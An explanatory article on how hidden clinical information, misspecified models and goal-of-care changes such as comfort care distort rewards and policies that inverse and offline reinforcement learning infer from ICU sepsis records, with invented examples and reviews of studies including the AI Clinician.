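Suppose every patient has the same recorded state, and the doctor must decide whether to give fluid. In 40% of patients, the doctor notices signs of fluid overload, such as swollen neck veins or crackling at the base of the lungs, but does not write them down. Extra fluid harms these patients.

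| Invented example | Share of patients | Survival with fluid | Survival without fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overload | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Overload | 40% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The doctor cares only about survival and makes no mistakes, so exactly the 60% without overload get fluid. Overall survival is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.82, and no other way of choosing would save more patients.

A large group of patients look identical to an analyst who has only the record. Of those who got fluid, 90% lived, compared with 70% of those who did not. Fluid seems to raise survival by 20 percentage points, yet the doctor withheld it from 40% of the patients.

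### Inferring a dislike of fluid

An analyst who wants to know the doctor's aims can fit the noisy-choice model, in which β sets how strongly choices depend on the value of each treatment. Let c be a possible dislike of giving fluid, measured in survival. With two treatments, the model reduces to:

P(fluid) / P(no fluid) = exp(β × (0.9 − c − 0.7))

The doctor gave fluid to 60% of the patients and withheld it from 40%, a ratio of 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405, so β × (0.2 − c) = 0.405. This equation has two unknowns, β and c, so the analyst has to assume a value for one of them.

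If the analyst sets β to 10, c comes out at about 0.16, so the doctor appears willing to give up 16 percentage points of survival to avoid giving fluid. The doctor in the example has no general dislike of fluid, but a clinician could easily think of a reason for this result, since too much fluid can end up in the lungs.

If the analyst instead rules out any dislike, β is estimated at about 2. That value describes a nearly careless doctor who two times in five picks a treatment with a survival rate 20 percentage points lower, whereas the real doctor never picks the worse treatment.

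Benac and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity. In their hypothetical case, Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure, and Treatment B is best for everyone else. Doctors always choose correctly, but nobody records blood pressure. Conventional inverse reinforcement learning might infer that B is better and that a quarter of doctors are choosing badly. It is equally plausible that the doctors are right and a measurement is missing. The fluid example adds a third explanation, that the doctor has an extra goal, but that explanation is false.

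### Fluid for everyone

Another analyst uses the same data to look for the treatment that maximises survival, and concludes that every patient should get fluid, with a predicted survival of 0.9. True survival under that policy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. The analyst expects 80 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than under the doctor, but there would be 80 more. All of the extra deaths are among patients with overload, whose survival drops from 0.7 to 0.5.

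Copying the doctor does not work either. The doctor matches treatments to patients using what the record omits, but an imitation model learns only that patients in this state get fluid 60% of the time. If it gives fluid to a random 60%, survival is 0.72, slightly lower than if everyone got fluid. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) shows more generally that a learner can perfectly mimic an optimal expert and still end up with a suboptimal policy.

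A policy copied from the records performs worse if the unrecorded condition is more common where the policy is used. On a ward where 80% of patients have fluid overload, a copy that gives fluid to a random 60% would achieve survival of 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the original doctor. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses such shifts. In its example, a simulated caregiver fails to learn to dress a person well because the training ignored the shift.

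### Misread rewards and biased outcome estimates

The two analysts made different errors, and either can occur without the other. The estimate of 0.9 for fluid is biased because the doctor gave fluid only to patients it would help. The reward is wrong because the doctor's best choice differed between patients the analyst could not tell apart.

The same record could have arisen differently. Suppose nobody has overload, and every patient would have a survival probability of 0.9 with fluid and 0.7 without. But 40% refuse the drip, for reasons unrelated to how they would respond, and the doctor respects their refusal. The survival estimates are now correct, and giving everyone fluid would achieve 0.9, though only by overriding the refusals. The noisy-choice model still yields an estimated dislike of fluid worth 0.16, but the doctor has no such dislike and is trying to keep patients alive by means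 they accept.

The refusal is not a hidden confounder, because it has no bearing on how patients respond. An analyst could therefore rule out hidden confounders correctly and still misread the doctor's aims. Private information can mislead reward inference whenever it changes which treatment best serves the clinician's goal, even if it leaves the outcome estimates unbiased. (A switch to comfort care can distort both.)

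Better outcome estimates would not fully solve the problem in the original example either. Suppose a randomised trial establishes the true averages, 0.74 with fluid and 0.70 without. The second analyst can now see that giving everyone fluid is worse than the doctor's 0.82. The first analyst still has to explain why 40% of patients went without a treatment that is better on average. If the model allows no dislike of fluid, β comes out at about 10, which still implies that the doctor makes the worse choice 40% of the time. If β is set to 50, the analyst infers a dislike of fluid worth 0.03.

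Biased outcomes can also distort a reward when the private information does not change which treatment is best. In the earlier invented table on vasopressors, the drug helped every group, yet survival was 66% with it and 82% without. Half of all patients received it, and the noisy-choice model produces an even split only if both treatments have the same value. The analyst must therefore infer that clinicians prefer vasopressors strongly enough to offset a 16-percentage-point loss in survival, whatever β is.

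*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a driving example in which the analyst already knows that the driver prefers more distance from the car in front. The data omit that car's braking, which affects both the driver's actions and the remaining distance. Even with the right kind of reward, standard inverse reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find a policy as good as the driver's.

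It also matters whether the expert could see the missing factor. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates information that only the expert has from disturbances that the expert cannot see. In its framework, both affect what happens next, but only the expert's information enters the reward. Swollen neck veins would be an example of such information. An unnoticed pump fault that delivered less fluid than the doctor ordered would be a disturbance.

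The missing information may be in the hospital's own records. This was true of a study by Cheng and colleagues on when to order blood tests, which Riachi and colleagues discuss. One of the study's objectives was a lower organ failure score, but the algorithm received no information about the treatments that change that score. Clinicians may test very sick patients more often, and those patients' scores may stay high, so frequent testing can look harmful for the patients who most need monitoring.

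### Larger samples and richer rewards

More patients would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 patients and β set to 10, the 95% confidence interval for the dislike of fluid runs from about −0.01 to 0.33, which just includes the correct value, zero. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, it runs from 0.14 to 0.18, which excludes zero.

The record doesn't include how patients with overload would fare if they got fluid, because the doctor never gave them any. Their survival rate with fluid is 0.5 in the example, but it could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing the data. The survival rate if everyone got fluid could therefore be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.94, and we can't tell from the data whether it is above or below the doctor's 0.82.

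Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, call this kind of doubt delphic uncertainty. They construct two "worlds" that produce the same data but have different best actions. One world has no hidden factor, and the other has two hidden types of case. They split the uncertainty about a policy's value into three parts, which come from chance in the outcomes, from having too little data, and from not knowing which world produced the data. Only the second part shrinks as the sample grows, so the third, delphic uncertainty, remains even with infinite data.

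A more flexible reward function can make things worse by fitting the error more closely. Suppose half the patients are under 65 and half are older. Overload affects 20% of the younger group and 60% of the older group. The doctor, still caring only about survival, gives fluid to 80% of the younger patients and 40% of the older ones. In the record, survival is still 0.9 with fluid and 0.7 without in both groups. If the reward can vary with age and β is 10, the inferred dislike of fluid is 0.06 for younger patients and 0.24 for older ones. The doctor therefore appears four times as reluctant to give fluid to older patients, despite valuing survival equally in both groups.

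The age-dependent dislike does better on the usual test, agreement with the doctor's decisions. The policy based on it gives fluid only to younger patients and matches 70% of those decisions, while the policy based on a single dislike gives everyone fluid and matches 60%. The age-dependent policy would also save more patients, with survival of 0.76 against 0.74, because age is a rough substitute for the signs of overload missing from the record.

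The inferred reward causes problems if the hospital starts to record overload and the software keeps using the same reward. For an older patient without overload, fluid adds 0.2 to survival, but the reward subtracts 0.24 for giving it. So the software withholds the fluid, and survival in this group is 0.7 instead of 0.9. The doctor's actual aim would still have worked after the change.

### Steinhardt and Evans on misspecified models

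Steinhardt and Evans set out the general problem in a 2017 essay, before the hypotension and ventilation studies. They were responding to the idea, associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that AI systems could learn human values by inverse reinforcement learning. They worried about misspecification, where the model cannot represent the true explanation of someone's behaviour. An analyst who is wrong about which actions were available to a person, what the person knew, or what long-term plan they were following can draw false conclusions about the person's values.

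A sensible plan can look irrational if the analyst underestimates what people know, as in the fluid example. The analyst can also overestimate what they know and mistake ignorance for preference. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café without knowing it has already closed. A model that assumes full knowledge would infer that the person wanted a walk. Clinicians are in the same position when a test result enters the database before they see it.

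They also ran a small simulation of a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a task and does it on the last. After six days of waiting, a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. Inferring a careless doctor with β of 2 explains behavior as noise in the same way. A second model, which allows for a tendency to put things off, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

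Steinhardt and Evans's most useful warning for medical researchers is that the correct account of someone's goals may predict their actions less well than a false one. With β at 10, a model in which the doctor cares only about survival predicts fluid for 88% of patients, while the model with the false dislike predicts the correct figure of 60%. An analyst who chose between them by predictive accuracy would reject the correct model. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. In medicine, that might mean giving more weight to the moments when a clinician changes treatment than to the many hours when treatment stays the same.

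They also argue that some errors would remain even with unlimited data from randomly chosen situations. Their example is a smoker who would keep smoking in almost any circumstances but may not value smoking. This problem is harder than missing bedside observations, because a hospital can start recording neck veins, but no new measurement of the smoker's behaviour would distinguish valuing cigarettes from being addicted to them.

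Later work analyses this concern mathematically. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) agree that the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models, including noisy choice. Their 2023 summary, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describes the necessary and sufficient conditions they derived for the kinds of misspecification each standard model can tolerate. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examines how sensitive the inferred reward is to such errors.

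### The Oberst and Sontag sepsis simulator

Nobody can compute the true result of an untried policy on real patients. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, avoided this problem by using a simple sepsis simulator. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) at levels such as low, normal or high, and 20% have diabetes, which makes their glucose fluctuate more. At each step the doctor can use any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. Patients go home, for a reward of +1, when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. They die, for a reward of −1, when at least three signs are abnormal at once. If neither happens within 20 steps, the reward is zero.

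The simulated doctor sees everything and follows the best possible policy, except that 5% of the time it chooses a random alternative. Oberst and Sontag generated 1,000 patients under this doctor, deleted glucose and diabetes from the data, and used the rest to estimate how patients respond to treatment. They then computed the best policy for the estimated model and tested it on new patients in the simulator. To measure the effect of the deletion, they repeated the procedure with nothing hidden. The figures below are averages over 100 repetitions.

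| Average reward per patient | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated doctor | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Learned policy, predicted by the estimated model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Learned policy, true result | −0.27 | −0.19 |

With the two variables hidden, the learned policy was expected to do far better than the doctor but did far worse. An average of −0.27 means that deaths outnumbered discharges.

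Oberst and Sontag traced part of the failure by examining patients who died under the doctor but, according to the estimated model, would have lived under the learned policy. These made up about 10% of the simulated patients. In one such case, the policy stopped all treatment while glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge. Abnormal glucose was fairly rare in the data, so most patients with three normal signs went home once treatment stopped, and the model could not distinguish the exceptions. A doctor reading the patient's full chart would have spotted the problem at once, so Oberst and Sontag recommend reviewing such cases individually.

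The right-hand column suggests that hidden information may not explain all of this. Even with every variable available, the learned policy scored −0.19, and the ranges of results across repetitions overlapped heavily (−0.59 to 0.05 with variables hidden, −0.41 to 0.00 without). A thousand patients were too few to learn from. The gap between predicted and actual results did shrink when nothing was hidden, from 1.08 to 0.77, but revealing glucose and diabetes also raised the number of possible states from 144 to 1,440, which left far fewer patients in each. Oberst and Sontag say that it is difficult to determine how much each factor contributed. The experiment shows that a policy can look excellent in the data and be dangerous in use, but not how much of the danger came from the missing variables.

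Later experiments with versions of the same simulator isolate the hidden factor better. Pace and colleagues hid diabetes and varied how strongly the doctor's choices depended on it. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning was vulnerable to this confounding. Imitation was less affected, though it still performed somewhat worse without knowing who had diabetes. Their measure of delphic uncertainty grew with the strength of the confounding and did not fall with more data. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes in their version of the simulator.

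*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) also hides diabetes status, and finds that estimates that ignore the confounding are much less accurate for patients with diabetes than for the rest. A model that averages over all patients mostly describes the 80% without diabetes, so, as with fluid for everyone, its average error can be small even when its error for the minority is large.

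### Hiding variables on purpose

These simulator studies test policies optimised for a known reward. Fewer studies test inverse reinforcement learning directly. Benac and colleagues did so with a simple navigation task, in which an expert turns left or right at a central region depending on a hidden variable. The algorithm is given only the expert's position. Conventional inverse reinforcement learning correctly predicted nearly every move outside that region but only 67.9% of moves within it, where the missing information mattered.

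In Benac and colleagues' second test, a simulator of chemotherapy for a slow-growing brain tumour, missing information was much harder to notice. The conventional method matched 93.7% of monthly treatment decisions when it had all but one of the variables. It still matched 87.9% when it had only the month and nothing about the tumour or the drug level, because the simulated patients were alike and their treatment followed a similar schedule. A reward inferred from the month alone cannot describe what the expert wanted to do to the tumour, but 87.9% would count as a good score in most of the hospital studies. The researchers scored predicted actions and did not measure how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones, so the evidence that the rewards go wrong still comes mainly from arithmetic like that in the fluid example.

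Pace and colleagues ran a comparable test on real records from more than 33,000 intensive care stays. They trained policies for giving fluids and vasopressors to avoid circulatory failure, and withheld up to 14 variables from training, including age, weight, sedation and various diagnoses. They then used the withheld variables to adjust their estimates of how well each policy would do. With nothing withheld, a standard offline reinforcement learning method scored 68.2 and imitation scored 65.4. With all 14 withheld, they scored 59.3 and 59.6, so reinforcement learning no longer had an advantage over imitation.

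The damage depended roughly on how strongly the missing variable had influenced treatment. Withholding surgical status, which had a modest influence, left the optimised policy ahead of imitation, 67.4 to 64.3. Age had a very strong influence, and without it the two were about level, with the optimised policy at 64.4 and imitation at 64.7. These scores are estimates from past data, and the adjustment covers only variables that the hospital recorded and the researchers then removed. Anything that clinicians saw but never entered would have affected every policy in the comparison, including those trained with nothing withheld.

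## Whose aims do recorded treatment decisions express?

The doctor in the fluid example decided alone and cared only about survival. In a real intensive care unit, the clinician who signs an order may be carrying out a family's decision or the hospital's protocol, working around a shortage of nurses or the price of a drug, or doing what the unit has always done. The database stores all of these orders in the same way, and an analyst who fits one reward to them treats them as the choices of a single imaginary clinician.

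### Doctors, families and protocols

SEP-1, a national quality measure for early sepsis care in the United States, includes intravenous fluid and repeat lactate tests. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, reports average hospital compliance of about 49%, with wide variation between hospitals. A doctor who doubts that a patient needs the fluid may order it anyway to meet the measure, and the recorded order will look the same as one from a doctor who believes the patient needs it.

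Treatment decisions also vary with staffing. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* summarises a survey of 282 units by Azoulay and colleagues, who found fewer decisions to limit life support in units with a full-time intensivist and doctors available at weekends.

Patients' and families' wishes strongly affect decisions about life support. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) asked 36 intensivists and fellows (doctors training in the specialty) at two Amsterdam hospitals whether they would continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it in each of 25 invented cases. The researchers fitted a model of the same exponential form as the noisy-choice model. The odds of continuing life support rather than withdrawing it were about 27 times lower if the patient or family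 would most likely find the expected disabilities unacceptable than if they might accept them. An extra 15 years of age lowered the odds about sixfold. Fellows gave frailty much more weight than intensivists did, though only ten fellows took part.

Thoral and colleagues wrote the cases, so they knew all the information the doctors had. An analyst using the usual sepsis data knows the patient's age but not the family's views, which are among the strongest influences on the decision.

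Even doctors with identical information disagree. In *Impact of advance directives on the variability between intensivists*, Smirdec, Jourdain and colleagues (2020) asked 123 French intensivists to imagine each of eight real patients with severe chronic illness in two situations involving septic shock. The doctors answered ten questions per patient on treatments such as intubation and dialysis, which gave a score from 0 (forgo nothing) to 10 (forgo everything). Two weeks later they answered again with the patient's written wishes in front of them. Seeing the wishes raised the average score from 4.92 to 6.02, but agreement between doctors, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Age, experience and religion did not explain the differences. An order to withhold dialysis may therefore depend on which doctor was on duty as well as on what the patient wanted.

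A single reward fitted to such a mixture may not describe anyone's aims. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the record. Eighty want every possible treatment, the other 20 have said that they would not want to live on machines, and the doctor follows each patient's wishes. With β at 10, the noisy-choice model infers a mild preference for life support, worth 0.14 on the scale used for survival in the earlier examples, although nobody in the example has a mild preference. The best policy for that reward would put all 100 patients on life support, including the 20 who refused it. Islam's method of learning separate policies for different groups would help only if the record distinguished the 20 from the 80.

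### When care turns to comfort

Withdrawal of life support is probably the most troublesome case for these methods, because the treatment changes abruptly when the objective does. Clinicians and the family conclude that further treatment won't give the patient a life the patient would accept. Staff then stop the vasopressor or ventilator, treat pain and breathlessness, and let the patient die.

Decisions to withhold or withdraw treatment are common in intensive care, including among patients with infections. In 43 French intensive care units, *Withholding or withdrawal of treatment under French rules* counted 1,132 deaths, of which 584 (52%) followed such a decision. After a withdrawal, 95% of patients died in the unit, half of them within about a day, compared with 50% after a decision only to withhold further treatment. At one French unit, Perche, Goutay and colleagues found decisions to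 withhold or withdraw treatment in 124 of 444 patients admitted for an infection (*Proceedings of Réanimation 2019, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress*, 2019).

Suppose a clinician stops a dying patient's vasopressor to relieve suffering while the patient's lactate is rising, and the patient dies that night. An imitation model fitted to many such cases predicts less treatment as shock gets worse. A method that optimises survival errs towards continuing treatment, because stopping the drug appears to have caused the death. Inverse reinforcement learning has to find a reward that makes stopping the drug a good decision, and the easiest one to find may be a penalty for treating very sick patients. A reward built only from blood pressure, lactate and survival can't represent the clinician's aim of relieving suffering.

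Code status would show this change of aim, but the usual sepsis data leave it out. *CODE STATUS*, reprodicu's guide to extracting the field, lists "Comfort measures only" among the entries in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Researchers can also recover when a patient's status changed. *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* used dates and times from MIMIC-IV to follow these changes in patients with bleeding around the brain.

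A do-not-resuscitate order is a poor substitute for the comfort-care label, because doctors who have agreed not to restart a patient's heart may still be treating the patient's shock. In *High Mortality in Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Patients with Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders*, 67 of 712 patients had such an order on admission to intensive care. These patients received vasopressors more often than the others, although 90% died in the unit.

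Sepsis researchers have often used the timing of death and of the last vasopressor to guess which patients were in comfort care, as in the AI Clinician data. A patient described by Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) in *Trajectory Inspection* shows what such a rule can miss. He collapsed, received vasopressors and antibiotics, and turned out to have advanced lung cancer. Twelve days after the end of the data used for learning, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. The only outcome the algorithm received was his death within 90 days, which counted against the fluids and vasopressors he was given in the first few days. In all five simulations run from his starting state, he survived under the learned policy. Ji and colleagues suggest that his clinicians may already have been aiming at comfort during the recorded period, while the algorithm was optimising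 survival.

### Did a model learn to withdraw treatment?

Ren and Liao (2026) argue in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* that a model can learn withdrawal as if it were a treatment for shock, which they call "toxic mimicry". They trained two models on data from sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. MedDT imitates clinicians' doses, using the patient's measurements, the earlier doses and the reward still to come. HCT-RL does not receive the earlier doses and is trained both to imitate clinicians and to seek higher reward.

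MedDT did much better than HCT-RL by the usual measure, with a squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742 in predicting clinicians' doses. Ren and Liao then ran three audits, in which they altered patients' measurements and checked how the recommended doses changed.

One audit added random noise to creatinine, on the assumption that this should hardly affect the dose. Another set lactate to each of 15 levels for the whole 24-hour window and left everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for more support as lactate rises, so treatment should increase. The remaining audit lowered blood pressure, either alone or with a rising heart rate and lactate. A sensible model should raise the vasopressor faster when all three worsen together.

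| Result on MIMIC-III | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in dose after noise in creatinine | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Faster vasopressor increase when all three signs worsen | almost none | yes |

As lactate rose, MedDT's treatment fell by about 15% before partly recovering at the highest levels, while HCT-RL's rose steadily by about 10%. Ren and Liao attribute the fall to comfort care, saying that very high lactate often coincides with a decision to stop treatment and that MedDT learned this association as a rule.

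That is plausible, but they only inferred that patients were receiving comfort care. They write that the records have no labels for the goal of care, although MIMIC-III includes code status. They also do not count how many patients with high lactate had moved to comfort care. Their data preparation follows the AI Clinician's, so the same exclusion rule may already have removed many of the clearest comfort-care cases.

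Other explanations fit the same curve. The lactate audit combines fluid and vasopressor into one score, so the fall could come from fluid alone, and clinicians may hold back fluid from a patient who has already had a lot. MedDT also receives the reward still to come as an input, and in this kind of work that reward usually depends on survival. Patients who survived a high lactate may have needed less treatment than those who died, and the model could learn that pattern even if no patient received comfort care. This would resemble the confounding by indication that biased learned policies against aggressive treatment in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*.

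The audit itself may contribute, because it raises lactate but leaves the earlier doses unchanged. The resulting patient has been in severe shock for a day, and the clinicians have not responded. In real records, such a patient's clinicians may well have stopped trying to reverse the shock. A low next dose would then be an accurate prediction of what clinicians do, but still a terrible recommendation for a patient who wants to live.

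The comparison with HCT-RL can't establish the cause, because the two models differ in their inputs, their training and their use of estimated values. In particular, HCT-RL's imitation component counts a decision to give a dose 21 times as heavily as a decision to give none, so the model learns relatively little from stopped treatment, whatever the reason for stopping. Another component gives extra weight to doses that clinicians rarely chose in a given state. Ren and Liao say this reduces the influence of palliative withdrawal, but if withdrawal is rare in that state, the extra weight would increase its influence.

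The lactate result also comes from one training run of each model, and that audit was not repeated on MIMIC-IV. The blood pressure audit, which measures the vasopressor alone, was repeated there, and MedDT gave less of the drug when heart rate and lactate worsened too. This is better evidence that the model responds wrongly to severe shock, a problem that was not apparent from its low imitation error. To test whether comfort care is the cause, researchers could delete everything after a "comfort measures only" entry, retrain MedDT with nothing else changed, and see whether the fall in dose disappears. Retraining it without the earlier doses would test the other part of the explanation.

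### Removing departures from the consensus

Bovenzi and colleagues worry instead that some recorded decisions are bad and distort the inferred reward. They applied a three-stage method to 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, and grouped the patients' conditions into 200 states for each disease.

1. Infer a reward from all the patients.
2. For each decision, compare the reward expected in the next state with the reward expected after the best available treatment. Average the shortfall over the stay, and remove the half of stays with the largest average shortfalls.
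3. Infer the reward again from the rest.

They remove whole stays because a stay with a few apparently poor decisions may include others that the method did not detect. They report similar trends when keeping 20% or 80% of stays.

In hypotension, the second reward penalised severe illness more clearly. Average lactate in the 25 lowest-scoring states rose from 4.5 to 5.3, and a blood marker of liver damage more than doubled. Removing half the stays at random instead hardly changed these averages, so the shift was not just an effect of having less data. In sepsis, the rewards changed a lot between the first inference and the second, and the changes were consistent across repeated runs. Bovenzi and colleagues describe the highest-scoring sepsis states after pruning as closer to clinical norms, yet the patients in them were breathing pure oxygen, which usually means that the lungs are failing.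 Clinicians are very unlikely to have been aiming for that.

The method removed patients from most demographic groups at similar rates, but removed Hispanic or Latino patients with sepsis more often. The groups differed more in how far their treatment fell short of the best treatment under the second reward. Among patients with hypotension, the average shortfall was 0.0098 larger for Black patients than for White patients, on a reward scale from −1 to 1, and 0.0138 larger for single patients than for married ones. The researchers conclude that Black patients and single patients would benefit more from consensus treatment. They found no significant group differences in sepsis, although in their introduction they describe the racial difference as a sepsis finding.

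"Benefit" here means a higher inferred reward, not better health. In both diseases, the removed stays were no more likely to end in death in hospital than the ones kept. Bad decisions don't always kill patients, so the removed stays could still include errors, but this result doesn't support calling their care worse.

### Error or better information?

A clinician may depart from the consensus by mistake, or because the patient has a feature that most similar patients lack. Departures of the second kind can easily look like mistakes. In *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, a study of 590 patients, those whose care followed the SEP-1 sepsis measure initially seemed less likely to die. But the other patients were harder to diagnose and treat. They more often had no fever, were confused, needed a procedure such as intubation, or had another acute illness. Researchers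 found many of these details only by reading the charts closely. When they adjusted for these differences, the apparent benefit of compliance disappeared.

That result shows only that the apparent harm came from the kind of patient involved, not that the departures were right. An analyst with only the usual table of vital signs and laboratory values could not have made the adjustment and would have classed many of these departures as errors.

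Comfort care is an even clearer example. A clinician who stops a vasopressor at a blood pressure of 50 departs as far as possible from the consensus but may be doing what the patient asked. Pruning would tend to remove that stay. The second reward might then more accurately describe care aimed at survival, but the label "suboptimal" would be wrong for the stay that was removed. The consensus can also be wrong. If most clinicians gave too much fluid, the method would discard the stays in which patients got the right amount.

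Some departures must reflect how doctors judge or value the same prospects, rather than mistakes or better information, because the French intensivists had the same facts about the same patients and still disagreed. Statistical methods can separate skill from preference only with further assumptions, but a chart reviewer can at least look for a reason. If a scan or a family meeting explains the change of treatment, the doctor probably had better information. A doctor who departs from colleagues in the same way with every kind of patient is more likely to be acting from habit.

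### Comparing patient groups

The same problem affects attempts to detect unequal care. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) take up the plan set out in *Identifying Disparities in Sepsis Treatment using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They propose to learn a treatment policy from one group of patients, such as men, and apply it to the recorded states of another, such as women. The result is meant to show how each woman would have been treated had she been a man. Any gap between that prediction and her actual treatment is a possible disparity.

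Jeong and colleagues prepared data on 9,306 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV and 54,594 patients from a network of 12 New England hospitals. The results so far are modest. An imitation model distinguished between treatment levels fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple plots suggested that women tended to receive less vasopressor than men but, for most of the stay, similar amounts of fluid. The method was meant to compare policies, but the researchers leave that comparison to future work.

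Unrecorded differences between the groups could create a disparity in this comparison or hide one. Suppose clinicians give a vasopressor to every patient in some recorded state except those receiving comfort care, who make up 10% of the men and 20% of the women. A policy learned from the men predicts that 90% of the women will get the drug. Only 80% do, which looks like undertreatment, although clinicians applied the same rule to everyone.

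Now suppose that nobody is in comfort care, but that bedside signs show that 80% of the men and 90% of the women need the drug. If clinicians give it to every man who needs it but leave out one in nine of the women who need it, 80% of each group gets the drug. The two inferred policies are then identical, and comparing them does not reveal that some women went without a drug they needed.

There is some evidence that goals and relationships differ between groups in these records. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Disparities and Mistrust in End-of-Life Care*, studied MIMIC-III patients who died in hospital or went on to a hospice or nursing facility. The median time on a ventilator was about 14 hours longer for Black patients than for White patients. The difference for vasopressors was not statistically significant. An inverse method applied to the two groups might infer that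 clinicians cared more about prolonging Black patients' lives. Boag and colleagues suggest instead that mistrust leads some patients and families to reject advice to stop treatment.

Researchers estimated mistrust from nurses' chart entries, using a model trained to predict which patients' notes mentioned refusing care or advice. Patients with the highest scores spent about 43 hours longer on ventilators than the rest, three times the gap between racial groups. The score had almost no correlation with two standard measures of severity, but its largest weight was on whether the patient was alert. People on ventilators are often sedated, so part of the 43 hours may reflect the patients' condition. Longer treatment at a family's request can also result from unequal care, if the family distrusts the staff because of how hospitals have treated people like them.

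Ren and Liao warn that a model that imitates withdrawal could undertreat disadvantaged groups if clinicians move them to comfort care more often. The ventilator data suggest the opposite pattern for Black patients in Boston, so the direction of the bias can't be assumed. An analyst could partly check for bias using the chart entries that Boag and colleagues extracted, which include family meetings, whether the patient had a health care proxy, and whether the patient understood and agreed with the plan. The analyst could add these to the state, compare only patients whose code status still called for full treatment, and see how much of the gap between groups remains.

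## What did sepsis policies trained on survival learn from the same records?

Researchers who use offline reinforcement learning choose the objective themselves, and in sepsis they usually choose survival. The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

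### How the AI Clinician works

Komorowski and colleagues developed the policy on 17,083 intensive care admissions for patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III. They tested it on 79,073 such admissions to 128 other American hospitals, drawn from a Philips database. They summarised each patient in 48 variables for every four-hour step, over up to 72 hours.

1. Sort the four-hour summaries into 750 groups of similar ones. Each group is a state, and two further states stand for survival and death at 90 days.
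2. In each state, count what happened after each of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. If 100 patients in one state got a certain treatment and 30 of them were in a second state four hours later, the probability of that move is 30%. Ignore treatments that clinicians gave fewer than five times in that state.
3. Give a reward of +100 for reaching survival, −100 for reaching death and 0 for any other move, with γ at 0.99.
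4. Start from a random policy and calculate the value of every state under it. In each state, switch to the treatment with the highest Q. Recalculate, and repeat until no treatment changes.

Step 4 is known as policy iteration, and the quantity it compares is:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) × [r(s′) + γV(s′)]

P(s′|s, a) is the probability estimated from the counts in step 2, and V(s′) is the value of the next state under the current policy. Nothing in the procedure describes how the drugs work, so the recommendations depend entirely on the counts. Many of the counts are small. The 750 states and 25 treatments make 18,750 combinations, and the 13,666 training admissions, at about 14 steps each, supply an average of roughly ten examples per combination. Most of those examples are of treatments that clinicians favoured.

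Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their policy from different groupings of the patients and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value. On average, that policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients in the Philips data were on a vasopressor 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30%.

The paper's main claim is that the policy's value was reliably higher than the clinicians', at an estimated 84.5 against 56.9 in the Philips data. A policy can reach 84.5 only if about 8% of patients or fewer die, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The trials of fluid strategies found hardly any difference in deaths, so an effect this large is suspicious. The estimates came from importance sampling, which gives most weight to past patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. The same method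 often scored a policy of never treating anyone above the clinicians. The paper also reports that deaths were rarest among patients whose doses were close to those the policy recommended, but confounding by indication could produce that pattern on its own.

In Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton went further and wrote that the system's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. Records can't show this for any single decision, because they contain only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. Wighton also wrote that the system had learned from about 100,000 patients, but most of those patients' records were used only to test it.

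### Six patients out of 632

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the policy from the published code, using 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions. They looked for patients whose recommended treatment was surprisingly aggressive or whose predicted outcome was surprisingly good, and compared simulations of those patients with their hospital notes.

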